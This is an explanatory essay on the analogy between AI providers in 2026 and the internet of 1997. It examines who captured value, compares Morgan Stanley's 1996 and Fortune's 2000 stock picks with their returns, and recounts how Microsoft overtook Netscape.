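# The 1997 internet analogy: who was expected to profit from the internet, who did, and what that says about AI providers

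## The comparison between AI and the internet of 1997

The 1997 internet analogy compares today's artificial intelligence industry with the internet in 1997, when the public had begun to use it but several of the companies that would earn most from it were small, in trouble or not yet founded. People usually use the analogy to argue that predicting which company will dominate AI is like predicting in 1997 which company would dominate the internet. A prominent recent version comes from Benedict Evans, an independent technology analyst and former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

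Evans made the comparison on Lenny's Podcast on 31 May 2026. The episode page, Lenny's Newsletter's *A rational conversation on where AI is actually going*, describes AI's "1997" as "early, exciting, and deeply uncertain about what comes next". Evans said that most of what people will do with AI does not exist yet, and that it is not clear how any of it will work once it does. *The most rational take on AI you'll hear this year* (2026), a digest of the episode, reports that Evans likened picking the winning lab today to wondering in 1997 whether it would be "Excite or Yahoo". Both companies ran portals, websites that combined search, news, email and shopping and were meant to be the page where every user started. Neither company came out on top, and Evans added that no one in 1997 would have picked Apple, then a struggling computer maker, either.

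The slides behind the interview, *AI eats the world* (Evans, 2026), present the same idea as an exercise in which the audience imagines asking in 1997 what the internet would change. Another slide lists things that once looked central to the internet, including AOL, Yahoo, the news service PointCast and VRML, a format for three-dimensional web pages. Sun and Netscape come next, with question marks. The list for generative AI is browsers, voice, app stores and wearables, each with a question mark. Evans publishes such a presentation twice a year, and the newest, from November 2026, is titled *AI Questions* (Evans, *Presentations*).

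Evans also makes a claim about how important AI is, which is easy to confuse with the claim about prediction. He says AI is as big a deal as the internet or mobile phones, but no bigger. Earlier, in Farnam Street's *Benedict Evans*, he called it the biggest thing since the iPhone, but no more than that. A reader who expects AI to change far more than the internet did can still accept that today's leading labs may not be the firms that profit. Rapid progress in the models doesn't settle who will profit either, since a technology can improve very fast while the money goes to someone other than its makers.

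How much the remark about Excite and Yahoo proves depends on why people in 1997 would have guessed wrong. They may have lacked the information, since Google became a company only in 1998 and Facebook only in 2004, so nobody could have chosen shares in either. If the winners of AI do not exist yet either, studying the present labs more closely will not help much. But most forecasters may instead have misread information they had, in which case their mistakes are worth learning from.

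Two months after the podcast, Evans wrote in *Ways to think about token pricing* that "analogies don't have predictive value". His example was the prediction, common around 2010, that Google's Android would beat Apple's iPhone software because Android was "open", as the combination of Windows and Intel chips had supposedly been when it beat the Mac. He does think past cases show a range of outcomes, since the makers of an expensive, scientifically impressive and world-changing technology can end up with either high or low margins.

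### The internet in 1997

Estimates of the number of internet users in 1997 range from about 70 million to 120 million, around 2% of the world's population. In the United States, fewer than one household in five had access at home. Nearly all of those households used dial-up, in which a modem turned the computer's data into sound and sent it over an ordinary telephone line. Nobody could use the line for a call while the computer was connected. The fastest home modems, new that year, were advertised at 56 kilobits per second, and many people had slower ones. At 33.6 kilobits per second, a common speed, a three-megabyte song file took about twelve minutes to download.

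In 1997, people mostly used the internet to send email, talk in chat rooms, read news and look things up. Some bought books or checked share prices. Video was impractical for almost everyone. Prominent companies included Netscape and Microsoft, which were competing for the browser market; AOL, which sold internet access to millions of American homes; and Yahoo and Excite. Sun Microsystems, Cisco and the telephone companies were less visible to the public but supplied the infrastructure. Amazon went public that May.

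AI in 2026 has a far larger audience than the internet had in 1997. Evans cites OpenAI's figure of more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, so he bases the comparison on how much people use the product rather than how many have tried it. Only about 5% of those users paid, and at least 80% sent fewer than 1,000 messages in all of 2025, or under three a day. Software development is the large exception, as Evans acknowledges, because programmers already have the product that many other professions are waiting for.

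AI is also harder to forecast than the internet was. In the mid-1990s, as Evans points out, people did not know what the internet would become, but they did know some physical limits. Computers were expensive, and telephone companies could not run fibre to every home within a year. Nobody knows equally firm limits for AI models, because nobody has a good theory of why they work so well. A new method could cut the computing a model needs by 90%, double demand, or do both.

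### The layers of the two industries

Every online service depends on a stack of technologies, and each level of the stack is called a layer. The table shows the layers of the internet in 1997 beside those of AI, with the layers closest to the user at the top.

| Internet, 1997 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Shops (Amazon) | Applications (chatbots, coding tools, software for particular professions) |
| Portals (Yahoo, Excite, AOL) | Applications |
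| Browsers (Netscape, Microsoft) | Models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google) |
| Carriers (AT&T, WorldCom) | Data centres (Amazon, Microsoft, Google) |
| Network equipment (Cisco) | Data centres |
| Chips and servers (Intel, Sun) | Chips (Nvidia, TSMC) |

The rows line up only roughly. Much of the disagreement about AI providers, the companies that train large models and sell access to them, is about which row of the left-hand column they belong in, and that choice determines most of the forecast. Evans, in *How will OpenAI compete?*, likens the chatbot to the browser. Both are little more than an input box and an output box, so it is hard for one company's version to stand out. If the comparison holds, a large company that already has access to customers can use that access to force its way into the market, as Microsoft did. Elsewhere he likens AI providers to mobile phone networks, which carry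 enormous traffic while other companies make the money from it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has compared his company both to Windows, a monopoly with high margins, and to an electricity utility, which has low margins.

AI providers also operate in more than one layer. OpenAI sells models to other firms and ChatGPT to the public. Google designs chips, runs data centres, trains models and owns applications with billions of users. *Up the Stack*, by Narayanan and Kapur, relies mainly on this point to argue against treating AI labs as mere suppliers of models. Labs are already moving into the layers above, and the paper argues that this will probably let them escape the fate of commodity sellers, though it would somewhat weaken competition and hurt customers who are locked in. Netscape and the carriers also had ambitions beyond their own layers, so the ability to try does not by itself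 distinguish AI providers from them.

### Who keeps the profit

Value capture is the share of a technology's economic benefit that a firm keeps as profit, with the rest going to rivals, suppliers or users. The standard account is in the economist David Teece's 1986 paper "Profiting from Technological Innovation". Teece wanted to explain why inventors so often lose to imitators. One of his cases was the British company EMI, which introduced the CT scanner in the early 1970s. Its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield won a Nobel Prize for the work, but EMI left the scanner business within about a decade, while General Electric prospered in it.

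Teece's answer starts with how easily others can copy the innovation. Patents, secrecy and know-how that engineers cannot easily write down all slow copying, which gives the inventor time to get established. When copying is easy, the profit tends to go to whoever owns the other things needed to bring the product to market, which Teece called complementary assets, such as factories, sales forces, repair services and a trusted brand. EMI had the better scanner at first, but General Electric had hospitals as customers and the engineers to service the machines.

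Owners of these assets can bargain for most of the profit if the assets are scarce and specific to the product, but they gain little advantage if anyone can rent them at a market price. Early on, firms compete over what the product should be, and assets built for one design may turn out useless. Once the market settles on a dominant design, firms compete on cost and scale, and the owners of the right assets pull ahead. The early competition is therefore different from the one that decides the profits, which explains why early internet leads proved fragile better than a general appeal to uncertainty does.

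An invented example shows how the division can change while the technology stays the same. Suppose a small law office pays $10 a month for a program that checks contracts, and would have paid as much as $30. The program's maker pays $5 of the $10 to an AI provider for the use of its model and spends $4 on staff and sales. Running the model costs the AI provider $2. (The example ignores the cost of training the model, which for real providers is very large.)

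| Monthly gain per customer | AI provider | Program maker | Law office |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One good model, one good program | $3.00 | $1.00 | $20.00 |
| Rivals match the model, whose price falls to $2.20 | $0.20 | $3.80 | $20.00 |
| Rivals also match the program, whose price falls to $6.50 | $0.20 | $0.30 | $23.50 |

The total benefit is $24 in every row. In the second row, the model has become a commodity, meaning that buyers treat it as interchangeable with other sellers' models, and the AI provider has lost its pricing power, the ability to charge well above cost without losing customers. Even if the number of customers rises from one million to ten million as the price drops, the provider's monthly profit falls from $3 million to $2 million.

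The move from the first row to the second fits a pattern that Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, described with Michael Raynor in *The Innovator's Solution* (2003). Their "law of conservation of attractive profits" holds that when one layer becomes a commodity, the chance to earn high profits usually reappears in an adjacent one. They argued that while a product is not yet good enough for its buyers, a firm that designs all the parts together can outdo rivals who assemble standard ones. Once the product is good enough, standard parts will do, assemblers compete on price, and the profit goes to whoever makes the part that still limits performance. In personal computers, Intel and Microsoft earned that profit, while the companies that assembled the machines competed for thin margins.

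"Law" is too strong a word. Christensen and Raynor give a reason why profit should move when one layer loses it, but it could go to the layer above or below, and predicting which takes knowledge of the particular industry. Competition can also reduce profits in two adjacent layers at once, as in the third row of the table, leaving users with nearly all the value. Evans's thesis, which he calls provisional, is that models are becoming commodities and that innovation will move up the stack. Even if he is right about the models, it doesn't follow that application makers will make large profits.

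### Four errors and three measures of success

A forecast about who will profit from a technology can go wrong in four ways, and one bad investment may combine several of them.

A *layer* error is a bet on the wrong part of the stack. In *Is OpenAI Today's Netscape?*, Battelle (2025) recalls that everyone in the early days of the web thought the browser was the most important new product, and he credits the venture capitalist Fred Wilson with the point that it was really the search engine. Mobile operators made a similar mistake about their own role. In an interview with Barry Ritholtz, published as *Transcript* (2018), Evans remembered the operators' concept videos from 1997 to 1999, which showed much of what people later did with phones. The operators expected to provide all of it themselves, but other companies did.

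A *firm* error is choosing the right layer but the wrong company. An investor who foresaw in 1997 that online search would be a superb business, but bought Excite stock, made this error.

An investor whose forecast is otherwise correct can still lose money by making a *price* error. The program maker in the second row of the table has a million customers and makes a profit of $3.8 million a month. Suppose an investor buys the whole company for 100 times its yearly profit, about $4.6 billion. Over ten years the profit quadruples, but by then buyers pay only 20 times yearly profit for such a company. It is now worth about $3.6 billion, so the investor has lost money unless the company has paid out large dividends.

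A *date* error is being right too early or too late. Wilson, in AVC's *Timing* (2018), observes that to profit from being right, an investor must either get the timing right or hold on until it comes right, and that most cannot stand to hold on. Gwern, in *Timing Technology*, argues that people can often foresee a technology long before it succeeds, but that the exact moment depends on bottlenecks too intricate to predict, so estimates are off by years or worse. An error of a few years can bankrupt a company that is burning cash and might otherwise have founded an industry.

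"Winner" also needs a careful definition, because a company can do well on one of market share, profit and shareholder return and poorly on another. Microsoft took most of the browser market, but Evans says this turned out not to matter, because other companies created the experiences and captured the value elsewhere. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, has a near-monopoly on the most advanced chips and, by Evans's figures, earned $53 billion in its last full year, less than half of what Apple alone earned. Mobile networks take in about a trillion dollars a year, yet their share prices have stayed roughly flat for twenty years while traffic grew by several orders of magnitude. A company that loses its market can still reward its early shareholders if a buyer pays a high price for it before the decline shows.

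## Two published lists of winners: Morgan Stanley in 1996 and Fortune in 2000

Evans is guessing at what forecasters would have said when he writes that people in 1997 would have been choosing between Excite and Yahoo. Some forecasters of the period published their choices with share prices, including Morgan Stanley in February 1996 and Fortune in August 2000.

### Five stocks in 1996

The earlier list appeared in *The Internet Report* (Meeker and DePuy, 1996), a guide of more than 300 pages for clients of the investment bank Morgan Stanley. It explained what the internet was, how large it might become and which companies stood to gain. Mary Meeker covered software and online services for the bank, and Chris DePuy worked on network equipment.

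In 1996, Morgan Stanley's analysts recommended five stocks, three of them equipment makers. Cisco made routers, which direct traffic between networks. Ascend made machines that let an internet service provider take calls from many customers' modems at once, and Cascade made switches for large networks. The other two were AOL and Intuit, which made the household finance program Quicken and was expected to profit from online banking. The analysts also liked Netscape but advised clients to wait, because its shares had risen steeply since the company went public in August 1995, were volatile and were hard to trade in large quantities.

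Meeker and DePuy knew their picks were expensive. The five stocks had risen an average of 257% during 1995 and traded at 59 times expected 1996 earnings. Meeker and DePuy admitted they were nervous about this, told clients to buy gradually and hold the whole group, and called pure internet stocks "way too risky for your grandmother".

Morgan Stanley based its case for equipment makers on a comparison with the American railroads. Its analysts described an investor in 1865 who could buy either a group of five companies with a near monopoly on railroad ties, the wooden beams under the rails, or one of twenty start-ups that each needed a great deal of capital to control the traffic in some region. They would buy the tie makers, which needed less capital and could sell to whichever railroad won. In this comparison, internet service providers were the railroads and equipment makers were their suppliers.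 Three of the best-known providers, UUNET, PSINet and Netcom, had told investors that they depended on Cisco as a sole supplier, and two of the three had said the same of Ascend and Cascade.

Investing in suppliers is a sensible way to avoid a firm error, since the investor doesn't need to know which of their customers will win. It offers much less protection against errors of price and date. Suppliers can sell only as much as their customers buy, and in the 1990s those customers were building with investors' money. Once investors stop funding them, all the customers cut their orders at about the same time, as happened to the equipment makers after 2000.

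Meeker and DePuy also expected the internet to develop in three phases, as the personal computer had. Infrastructure would dominate the early years, then value would shift to software and services, and finally to content and "aggregation", which meant gathering other people's material in one place, as AOL and Yahoo did. Their theory resembles the law that Christensen and Raynor proposed seven years later, except that Meeker and DePuy expected profit always to move up the stack. An investor who believed in the three phases would have had to sell the equipment makers at some point. Meeker and DePuy gave no signal for when to do so, and their general advice was to hold for the long term.

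### The revenue forecast

They put numbers on the theory in a table of internet-related revenue, condensed here.

| Revenue, $ billion | 1995 (estimate) | 2000 (forecast) | Share of 2000 total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Infrastructure built for the internet (network equipment, security, service providers) | 2.2 | 14.0 | 18% |
| Infrastructure that benefits indirectly (PCs, servers, chips, telecoms) | 11.0 | 43.0 | 54% |
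| Software and services | 0.9 | 5.1 | 6% |
| Content and aggregation, without commerce | 1.7 | 12.0 | 15% |
| Commerce and transactions | 0.2 | 5.0 | 6% |
| Total | 15.9 | 79.1 | |

Infrastructure of both kinds comes to $57 billion, or 72% of the forecast for 2000, while commerce and transactions come to only $5 billion. But $40 billion of the $57 billion is PCs, servers and chips, which were existing industries that the internet was expected to help. Including them makes the forecast look more wrong than it was about the layers where Amazon and Google later made so much money. If one leaves out the indirect row, the top layers (content, aggregation and commerce) start slightly behind infrastructure in 1995 and overtake it by 2000, with $17 billion against $14 billion. The shift from infrastructure to the top layers was therefore already well under way within five years in the forecast.

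The forecast's accuracy is hard to judge. HPCwire (2001) reported a University of Texas estimate that the American internet economy would be worth $830 billion in 2000, more than ten times Morgan Stanley's figure for the world. But the Texas researchers counted far more. Cisco, which sponsored the research, described a bottom layer of service providers, network equipment and PC makers, much like what Morgan Stanley had counted. The top layer, according to ClickZ's *Net Economy Casts Wide Net*, included Amazon's sales and the online sales of ordinary retailers such as Wal-Mart. Critics complained that the method counted some money two or three times, like adding up the price of the wheat, the flour and the bread. The researchers replied that they had subtracted the overlap.

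Narrower comparisons suggest that Meeker and DePuy's forecasts were too low, but by much less than a factor of ten. They expected all the world's online services and search engines to take in $6 billion in 2000, and AOL alone took in $6.9 billion in its financial year to June 2000. They forecast $5 billion for commerce and transactions, and American online retail sales in 2000 were somewhat over $25 billion. But the sales figure includes the full price of the goods, and Meeker and DePuy counted only "incremental" revenue from online transactions. If they meant something like a shop's margin, a margin of one fifth on $25 billion would give the $5 billion they predicted.

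They also underestimated the number of users, expecting 152 million people to use the web in 2000, up from 9 million in 1995. The White House (2000) put the number with internet access that year at 304 million. Morgan Stanley counted only people who went online at least two or three times a month, which would exclude some of the 304 million but probably not half. Blockworks' *Underestimating tomorrow* (2026), a thirty-year retrospective on the guide, quotes a recent study's conclusion that most of Meeker's boldest projections turned out to be conservative. So excessive optimism about the internet cannot explain why the picks went wrong.

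The forecast ended in 2000, and the balance between the layers shifted much further afterwards. In 2024 Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion and Amazon about $638 billion, while Cisco, still the leading maker of network equipment, had about $54 billion. Even if every number in the 2000 column had been correct, the column would not have described the mature industry.

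### What became of the five picks

The table below shows what one dollar invested in each stock at the end of 1995 was worth at the end of 2005. The values are adjusted for share splits and calculated as if the investor kept any shares received in a takeover.

| Stock | Price over expected 1996 earnings | What happened to the company | $1 after ten years |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| AOL | 61 | Merged with Time Warner in 2001 | $7.30 |
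| Cisco | 25 | Remained independent | $4.10 |
| Intuit | 76 | Remained independent | $2.05 |
| Ascend | 69 | Lucent bought it in 1999 | under $0.20 |
| Cascade | 66 | Ascend bought it in 1997 | under $0.20 |

An equal investment in all five turned each dollar into about $2.75. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, turned it into about $2.40 with dividends. More than half of the portfolio's final value came from AOL. The other four turned each dollar into an average of about $1.60, less than the index did.

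AOL comes first despite its merger with Time Warner, which was a disaster for people who held Time Warner shares or bought AOL near its peak. Someone who had bought AOL for $38 at the end of 1995 could lose most of the later gains and still be far ahead.

Lucent, a maker of telephone equipment, agreed in January 1999 to buy Ascend for 0.825 of a Lucent share per Ascend share, an offer CNNfn (1999) valued at about $89 per share. The $20 billion deal was meant to create a rival to Cisco. An investor who had paid $41 for an Ascend share had more than doubled the money in three years, but the S&P 500 had also doubled. The investor then had to decide whether to keep the Lucent shares, which fell below a dollar in 2002. Cascade's shareholders, whom Ascend had paid in its own shares, faced the same choice. Lucent later merged with the French company Alcatel, and Nokia absorbed the combined firm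 in 2016.

The date of sale mattered more than the choice of stocks. At the end of 1999 the same five holdings were worth more than ten times their cost, but six years later they were worth less than three times. Intuit, the least obvious internet company of the five and the most expensive relative to expected earnings, had lagged the index after ten years. By the end of 2024, however, its shares were worth nearly fifty times their 1995 price, compared with about fourteen times for Cisco.

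### What Meeker and DePuy saw coming

Morgan Stanley's warnings were often better than its picks. It left internet service providers out of its portfolio because more than 3,000 firms already sold access and almost anyone could start another, so prices were likely to fall. Investors valued UUNET at 20 times its sales and PSINet at 25 times. Morgan Stanley conceded that leaving the providers out had so far been a mistake, since their stocks had risen by 73% on average in 1995. PSINet went bankrupt in 2001, and WorldCom, which had acquired UUNET, went bankrupt in 2002.

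They also saw threats to several companies they admired. Sun supplied an estimated 32% of internet servers, but they thought cheap machines with Intel chips and Microsoft software might become standard in corporate computing and squeeze Sun's margins. They observed that free software rarely beats an established competitor unless it comes bundled with the operating system, in which case it usually wins, and warned that Microsoft's ability to bundle could "prove insurmountable" for Netscape. They thought that if consumers moved quickly to the open internet, AOL would at worst become an ordinary access provider that also sold advertising, which would still be a decent business.

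Meeker and DePuy identified in print the mechanisms that would hurt Netscape and Sun, which is strong evidence against the idea that people in the mid-1990s simply lacked the information. They could not tell how fast or how completely those mechanisms would work, and they still named both companies among the leaders in their segments.

There was less information about the top layers. Morgan Stanley's report divided the internet into sixteen segments and listed the strongest companies in each. For "information" it listed "None yet". For organising and aggregating the web, it listed AOL, Microsoft and Starwave, a producer of sports and entertainment sites, and placed Yahoo on the chart without naming it as a leader. For online payments, it listed CyberCash, DigiCash and First Virtual. None of the three built a lasting payments business, and PayPal, which did, began only in 1998. These picks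 were clear errors, because the layers themselves proved valuable.

Morgan Stanley listed CUC International, which sold memberships in shopping clubs, as the leader in commerce. Amazon, which had opened in July 1995, was not on the commerce chart. The SEC, the American stock market regulator, later alleged that CUC had inflated its operating income by more than $500 million between 1995 and 1997, in a scheme directed by its chairman, Walter Forbes. A jury convicted Forbes in 2006. Analyzing layers or network effects would not have caught this, because the analysts were working from false figures.

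Meeker soon corrected the omission of Amazon. *Meeker's smart call on Amazon* (Sellers, 2010) reports that by the spring of 1997 she was predicting that Amazon, soon after its flotation, would be worth more than the bookseller Barnes & Noble. Amazon passed Barnes & Noble on 9 June 1998, when each was worth about $2.4 billion. The story comes from a former colleague's memory thirteen years later, so the details may be embellished. Still, it suggests that at least one well-placed person in 1997 could identify an eventual winner, and that a year of evidence had made a difference.

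Meeker and DePuy did not claim to know most of the eventual winners. They were "absolutely certain" that companies nobody had yet heard of would be important, and that some of the best companies of 1996 would become also-rans. They supported this with the record of earlier technology companies. Of the 581 American technology companies that went public between 1980 and 1994, 45% traded below their initial price at the end of that period, and only 16, or about 3%, had risen tenfold. Of the hundred largest PC software companies in 1981, only 17 were still on the list in 1995.

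At that rate, five companies drawn at random would have about a 13% chance of including at least one tenfold gain. Two of the five picks, Cisco and AOL, had risen more than tenfold by the end of 1999. The picks may have been chosen well, but the late 1990s were also an unusually good time to own technology stocks, and neither company was still above that level in 2005. Morgan Stanley (2026) again used base rates to assess OpenAI's late-2025 projection that its sales would grow from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029, or 108% a year.

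### Fortune's ten stocks

By August 2000, forecasters had far more information to work with. They also had a warning, because Morgan Stanley's index of internet stocks had fallen by 42% since January, as McMillan (2000) noted that month in *Ten tech musts to keep*.

*10 Stocks To Last The Decade* (Rynecki, 2000), published in *Fortune*, offered readers a "buy-and-forget portfolio". It began with four trends that the magazine expected to transform the economy: communications networks, entertainment, the savings of ageing baby boomers, and biotechnology. The magazine then consulted well-known fund managers, read financial statements and tried out products. Its choices weren't eccentric, since IndustryWeek's *Titans for 2001*, another list of expected leaders, also included Nokia, Oracle and Enron, along with Cisco and the fibre maker Corning.

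CBS News' *How Not to Create a Fortune* worked out what each stock returned from January 2000 to December 2009.

| Stock | Business | Price in August 2000 | Total return, 2000–2009 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Genentech | Biotechnology | $150 | +182% |
| Oracle | Database software | $74 | −12% |
| Charles Schwab | Brokerage | $36 | −17% |
| Univision | Spanish-language television | $113 | −31% |
| Morgan Stanley | Investment bank | $89 | −40% |
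| Viacom | Television and film | $69 | −61% |
| Broadcom | Communications chips | $237 | −65% |
| Nokia | Mobile phones | $54 | −67% |
| Nortel | Optical network equipment | $77 | −100% |
| Enron | Energy and bandwidth trading | $73 | −100% |

The average pick lost 31%, while the S&P 500 lost 9%. Without Genentech, the average loss was 55%. These figures understate the losses after the article appeared, because they start seven months earlier and several of the stocks rose in between. Measured from August prices, Oracle had fallen by about a third by the end of 2009 and Broadcom by about 80%. ThinkAdvisor (2007) measured from the article's publication and found that $100,000 split equally among the ten stocks had shrunk to $52,437 after seven years, while the S&P 500 was about where it had started.

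Most of the losses came from the high share prices in 2000. Nokia was the world's largest maker of mobile phones in both 2000 and 2009, yet its shareholders lost two thirds of their money between those years. Broadcom's annual sales roughly quadrupled over the same period. Rynecki reported that Broadcom traded at 255 times its expected earnings and Nortel at about 114 times, and defended both prices by citing profit growth of 50% a year at Broadcom and 30% at Nortel. If its share price had stayed flat, either company would have had to sustain that growth for more than six years to bring the multiple down to 20.

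Rynecki was impressed that Enron's website had handled $100 billion of energy trades, more online commerce than any other company, and that it was about to handle trades in network capacity too. The $100 billion was the value of the contracts traded, which is a poor measure of what Enron earned. Enron's accounts, like CUC's, turned out to be fraudulent, and the company filed for bankruptcy in December 2001.

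### Whether four more years of evidence helped

Fortune's 2000 list did worse than Morgan Stanley's 1996 list, even relative to the market. Over ten years, Morgan Stanley's five stocks ended about 15% ahead of the S&P 500, and Fortune's ten ended about 24% behind it. Fortune had four more years of information, which suggests that a shortage of information was not the main problem in 1996. The comparison is rough, because each list's average depends largely on one stock, and because Fortune was choosing from the whole economy and its only large gain came from a biotechnology company.

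By August 2000 Amazon, eBay and Yahoo were public companies, and Google was two years old and still private. Fortune included none of them. Its internet picks were mostly suppliers: Nortel for optical equipment, Broadcom for chips, Oracle for business software and Enron for bandwidth. Meeker and DePuy had expected such suppliers to matter most at the beginning, but four years later Fortune was still recommending them, at higher multiples of earnings. Rynecki saw part of the danger and warned that Dell and the storage company EMC, two of the great stocks of the 1990s, were unlikely to repeat their performance, but then used them as models of what to look for next.

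The additional evidence was mostly four years of rapid growth, which everyone else in the market could see too. It made companies such as Nortel look safer than Cisco had in 1996, when Cisco's shares cost 25 times its expected earnings. By the time these companies' success seemed proven, buyers had to pay in advance for another decade of it.

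## Netscape and the browser as a platform

Meeker and DePuy advised their clients to wait before buying Netscape, whose share price already reflected expectations of far more than browser sales. Many investors and journalists, and some Microsoft engineers, believed that the browser would become the next computing platform and that Windows would stop mattering.

### The threat to Windows

A platform is software on which other companies build their programs. Windows offered programmers thousands of ready-made functions, called application programming interfaces (APIs), for jobs such as displaying text. A program that relied on them would not run on another operating system until someone adapted it. Most software companies therefore wrote for Windows, which had the most users, and people bought Windows because it had the most programs. This was a network effect, in which a product becomes more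 useful to each user as more people use it. In the government's antitrust case against Microsoft, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson called it the "applications barrier to entry" (*Findings of Fact*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, November 1999).

Netscape's browser, Navigator, offered a way around the barrier. It ran on more than fifteen operating systems and had some APIs of its own, so a program that used only those APIs would run on all of those systems. People could also use Navigator without giving up Windows. In May 1995 Netscape agreed to ship every copy with Java, a programming language from Sun designed so that one program could run on any kind of computer. If enough good programs appeared for Navigator and Java, buyers could choose whichever operating system was cheapest, and Windows would become a commodity.

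Microsoft took this seriously early on. On 26 May 1995 its chief executive, Bill Gates, sent his executives a memo called "The Internet Tidal Wave", which Petri's *20 Years Later* (2015) reprints. Gates called the internet the most important development since the IBM PC of 1981. He wrote that Netscape had 70% of browser use and was trying to "commoditize the underlying operating system". Netscape's co-founder, Marc Andreessen, reportedly dismissed Windows as "a poorly debugged set of device drivers". On 27 May Ben Slivka, who led the team building Microsoft's own browser, Internet Explorer, predicted in *The Web is the Next Platform* that the web would grow to rival and even surpass Windows. His "nightmare scenario" was a $500 machine that attached to a television and did everything through the web. A Windows PC then cost about $2,000, and two thirds of homes had no computer.

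The browser was far from ready to serve as a software platform. Windows 98 offered programmers nearly ten thousand APIs, while Navigator and Java together offered fewer than a thousand, too few for a full word processor. The forecasters were right that software would move to the browser, but they were about ten years early. Google launched its browser-based word processor in 2006.

### The flotation and the forecasts

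Netscape went public on 9 August 1995 at $28 a share. Newsweek reported that the price reached $74.75 within minutes and $174 by early December, and that Netscape hoped to become "the Microsoft of the Internet". By Time's figures, the company was worth $3.5 billion, about 44 times its 1995 sales of $80 million. Morgan Stanley's analysts had been put off PSINet by a valuation of 25 times sales.

Some journalists were sceptical. In a December article, also in the Elon University database, David Einstein of the San Francisco Chronicle asked how a company with less than $21 million in quarterly sales could trade at $171 a share. He answered that nobody knew. He also thought the comparison with Microsoft was wrong, because no company could dominate the internet as Microsoft dominated personal computers.

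The technology writer George Gilder expected Andreessen to replace Gates as the most powerful man in computing, according to Elon University. He also claimed that profits in desktop software would soon move from Microsoft to companies like Netscape, and Myhrvold, McNealy and colleagues (1995) responded to this claim in *George Gilder and his critics*. Nicholas Negroponte of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected hundreds of browsers, with Netscape's as only one of them, in a reply of October 1995 also held by Elon University. Jesse Berst, the editor of a newsletter about Windows, came closest to what happened. In a reply preserved by Elon University, he wrote that whenever Gates saw a threat, he used his existing monopolies to force his way into the new market. Berst had no special knowledge of the internet and based his view on how Microsoft had behaved before.

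### How Microsoft overtook Netscape

Microsoft first tried to divide the market. At a meeting on 21 June 1995, it proposed that Netscape build on Microsoft's internet technology in Windows 95 instead of offering a rival platform. Netscape could keep the browser business on other operating systems and would get early access to technical information. Netscape declined. Microsoft then waited until late October to give Netscape an API it needed, and Netscape's Windows 95 browser missed most of the holiday season.

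Microsoft also had to make a browser that people would accept. Five or six developers worked on Internet Explorer in early 1995 and more than a thousand in 1999. Microsoft spent over $100 million a year developing it, more than Netscape's total sales in 1995. The first version, released in July 1995, was clearly worse than Navigator. Some reviewers rated the third version, released in 1996, as highly as Navigator, and when the fourth came out in late 1997, reviewers were evenly divided between the two browsers.

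Netscape charged internet access providers $15 to $20 for each copy of Navigator, while Microsoft gave Internet Explorer away. Brad Chase, a Microsoft vice-president, told sales staff in 1996 to worry about browser share even though the browser was "a no revenue product". Netscape stopped charging for its browser in January 1998.

Microsoft's managers did not expect an equally good, free browser to be enough to win users from Netscape, because the public associated the web with Netscape. They concentrated on the two channels through which most people got a browser, computer makers and internet access providers. Computer makers installed Windows on their machines before selling them. Microsoft included Internet Explorer with Windows, forbade the makers to remove the browser's icons and cut the price of Windows for those that promoted it. Access providers usually included a browser with their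 sign-up software. Microsoft's studies showed that people tended to use whichever browser was most readily available and rarely switched.

The most important contract was with AOL. In March 1996 AOL agreed to build Internet Explorer into its software and to limit other browsers to 15% of the copies it shipped. In return, Microsoft put AOL in a folder on the Windows desktop, although AOL was the main competitor of Microsoft's own online service, MSN. Ten of the fifteen largest access providers in North America also accepted limits, usually 25%.

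The table shows the results, using figures from the U.S. Department of Justice's (2006) copy of the findings. AdKnowledge, an advertising company, recorded which browser people were using each time one of its advertisements appeared.

| Date | Navigator | Internet Explorer | Basis |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| January 1996 | above 80% | about 5% | Estimates Microsoft used |
| January 1997 | 77% | 20% | AdKnowledge |
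| November 1997 | 55% | 36% | Estimates Microsoft used |
| August 1998 | 48% | 49% | AdKnowledge |
| January 2001 | below 40% | above 60% | Judge's prediction in 1999 |

Microsoft's economic witness disputed the figures for 1997, citing a survey in which Navigator held steady at 55% or 56% while Internet Explorer took users from smaller browsers. Jackson rejected the survey, partly because many respondents had misunderstood the questions. Jackson's own prediction for 2001 was too low, as Internet Explorer's share passed 90% within a few years.

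Jackson thought that bundling Internet Explorer with Windows, the reason people often give for Microsoft's win, had probably helped, but he put more weight on the contracts. His best evidence compared Internet Explorer's share among customers of different access providers.

| Access provider | January 1997 | August 1998 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Providers under no restrictions | about 20% | about 30% |
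| All providers | 22% | 49% |
| AOL and its subsidiary CompuServe | 22% | 87% |

The groups started almost level, which makes the comparison unusually informative. Internet Explorer was free and of the same quality for all these customers, so if only quality and price had mattered, it should have gained about as much in each group. But AOL's subscribers were less experienced than most and less likely to replace the browser they were given. The figures also don't show how much of the effect came from making Internet Explorer the default and how much from restricting Navigator. AOL had meant to build in only one company's browser anyway, so Microsoft might have gained much of that share without the restrictions.

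### The sale to AOL

On 24 November 1998 AOL agreed to buy Netscape for shares worth $4.3 billion. It wanted Netscape's portal, e-commerce software, brand and engineers, and an alternative to depending on Microsoft. AOL's executives told their board that adopting Navigator would shift the browser market from about 50/50 to 65/35 in Netscape's favour. But AOL kept Internet Explorer, because Microsoft would otherwise have removed AOL from the Windows desktop. The folder on the desktop had brought in 970,000 subscribers in a year, 11% of AOL's new customers.

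Netscape's first shareholders made money even though the company had lost its market. A share bought for $28 in the IPO had split into two by 1998, and AOL's offer valued the pair at nearly $80. The S&P 500 had roughly doubled in the meantime. But few members of the public could buy at $28. At AOL's offer price, someone who had bought at the first day's close of $58.25 had gained about a third, and someone who had paid $171 had lost more than half. AOL's own shares then rose so fast that by the time the sale closed in March 1999, even someone who had paid $171 had roughly recovered their money.

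### The expected toll on commerce

The opposite forecast, that Microsoft would control the internet, was also in print by the end of 1995. Time's *Bill Gates*, a profile published that December, reported that Microsoft planned to make online payments secure and to "collect a small toll off each and every one". Microsoft's control of the internet looked more likely as Internet Explorer gained on Navigator.

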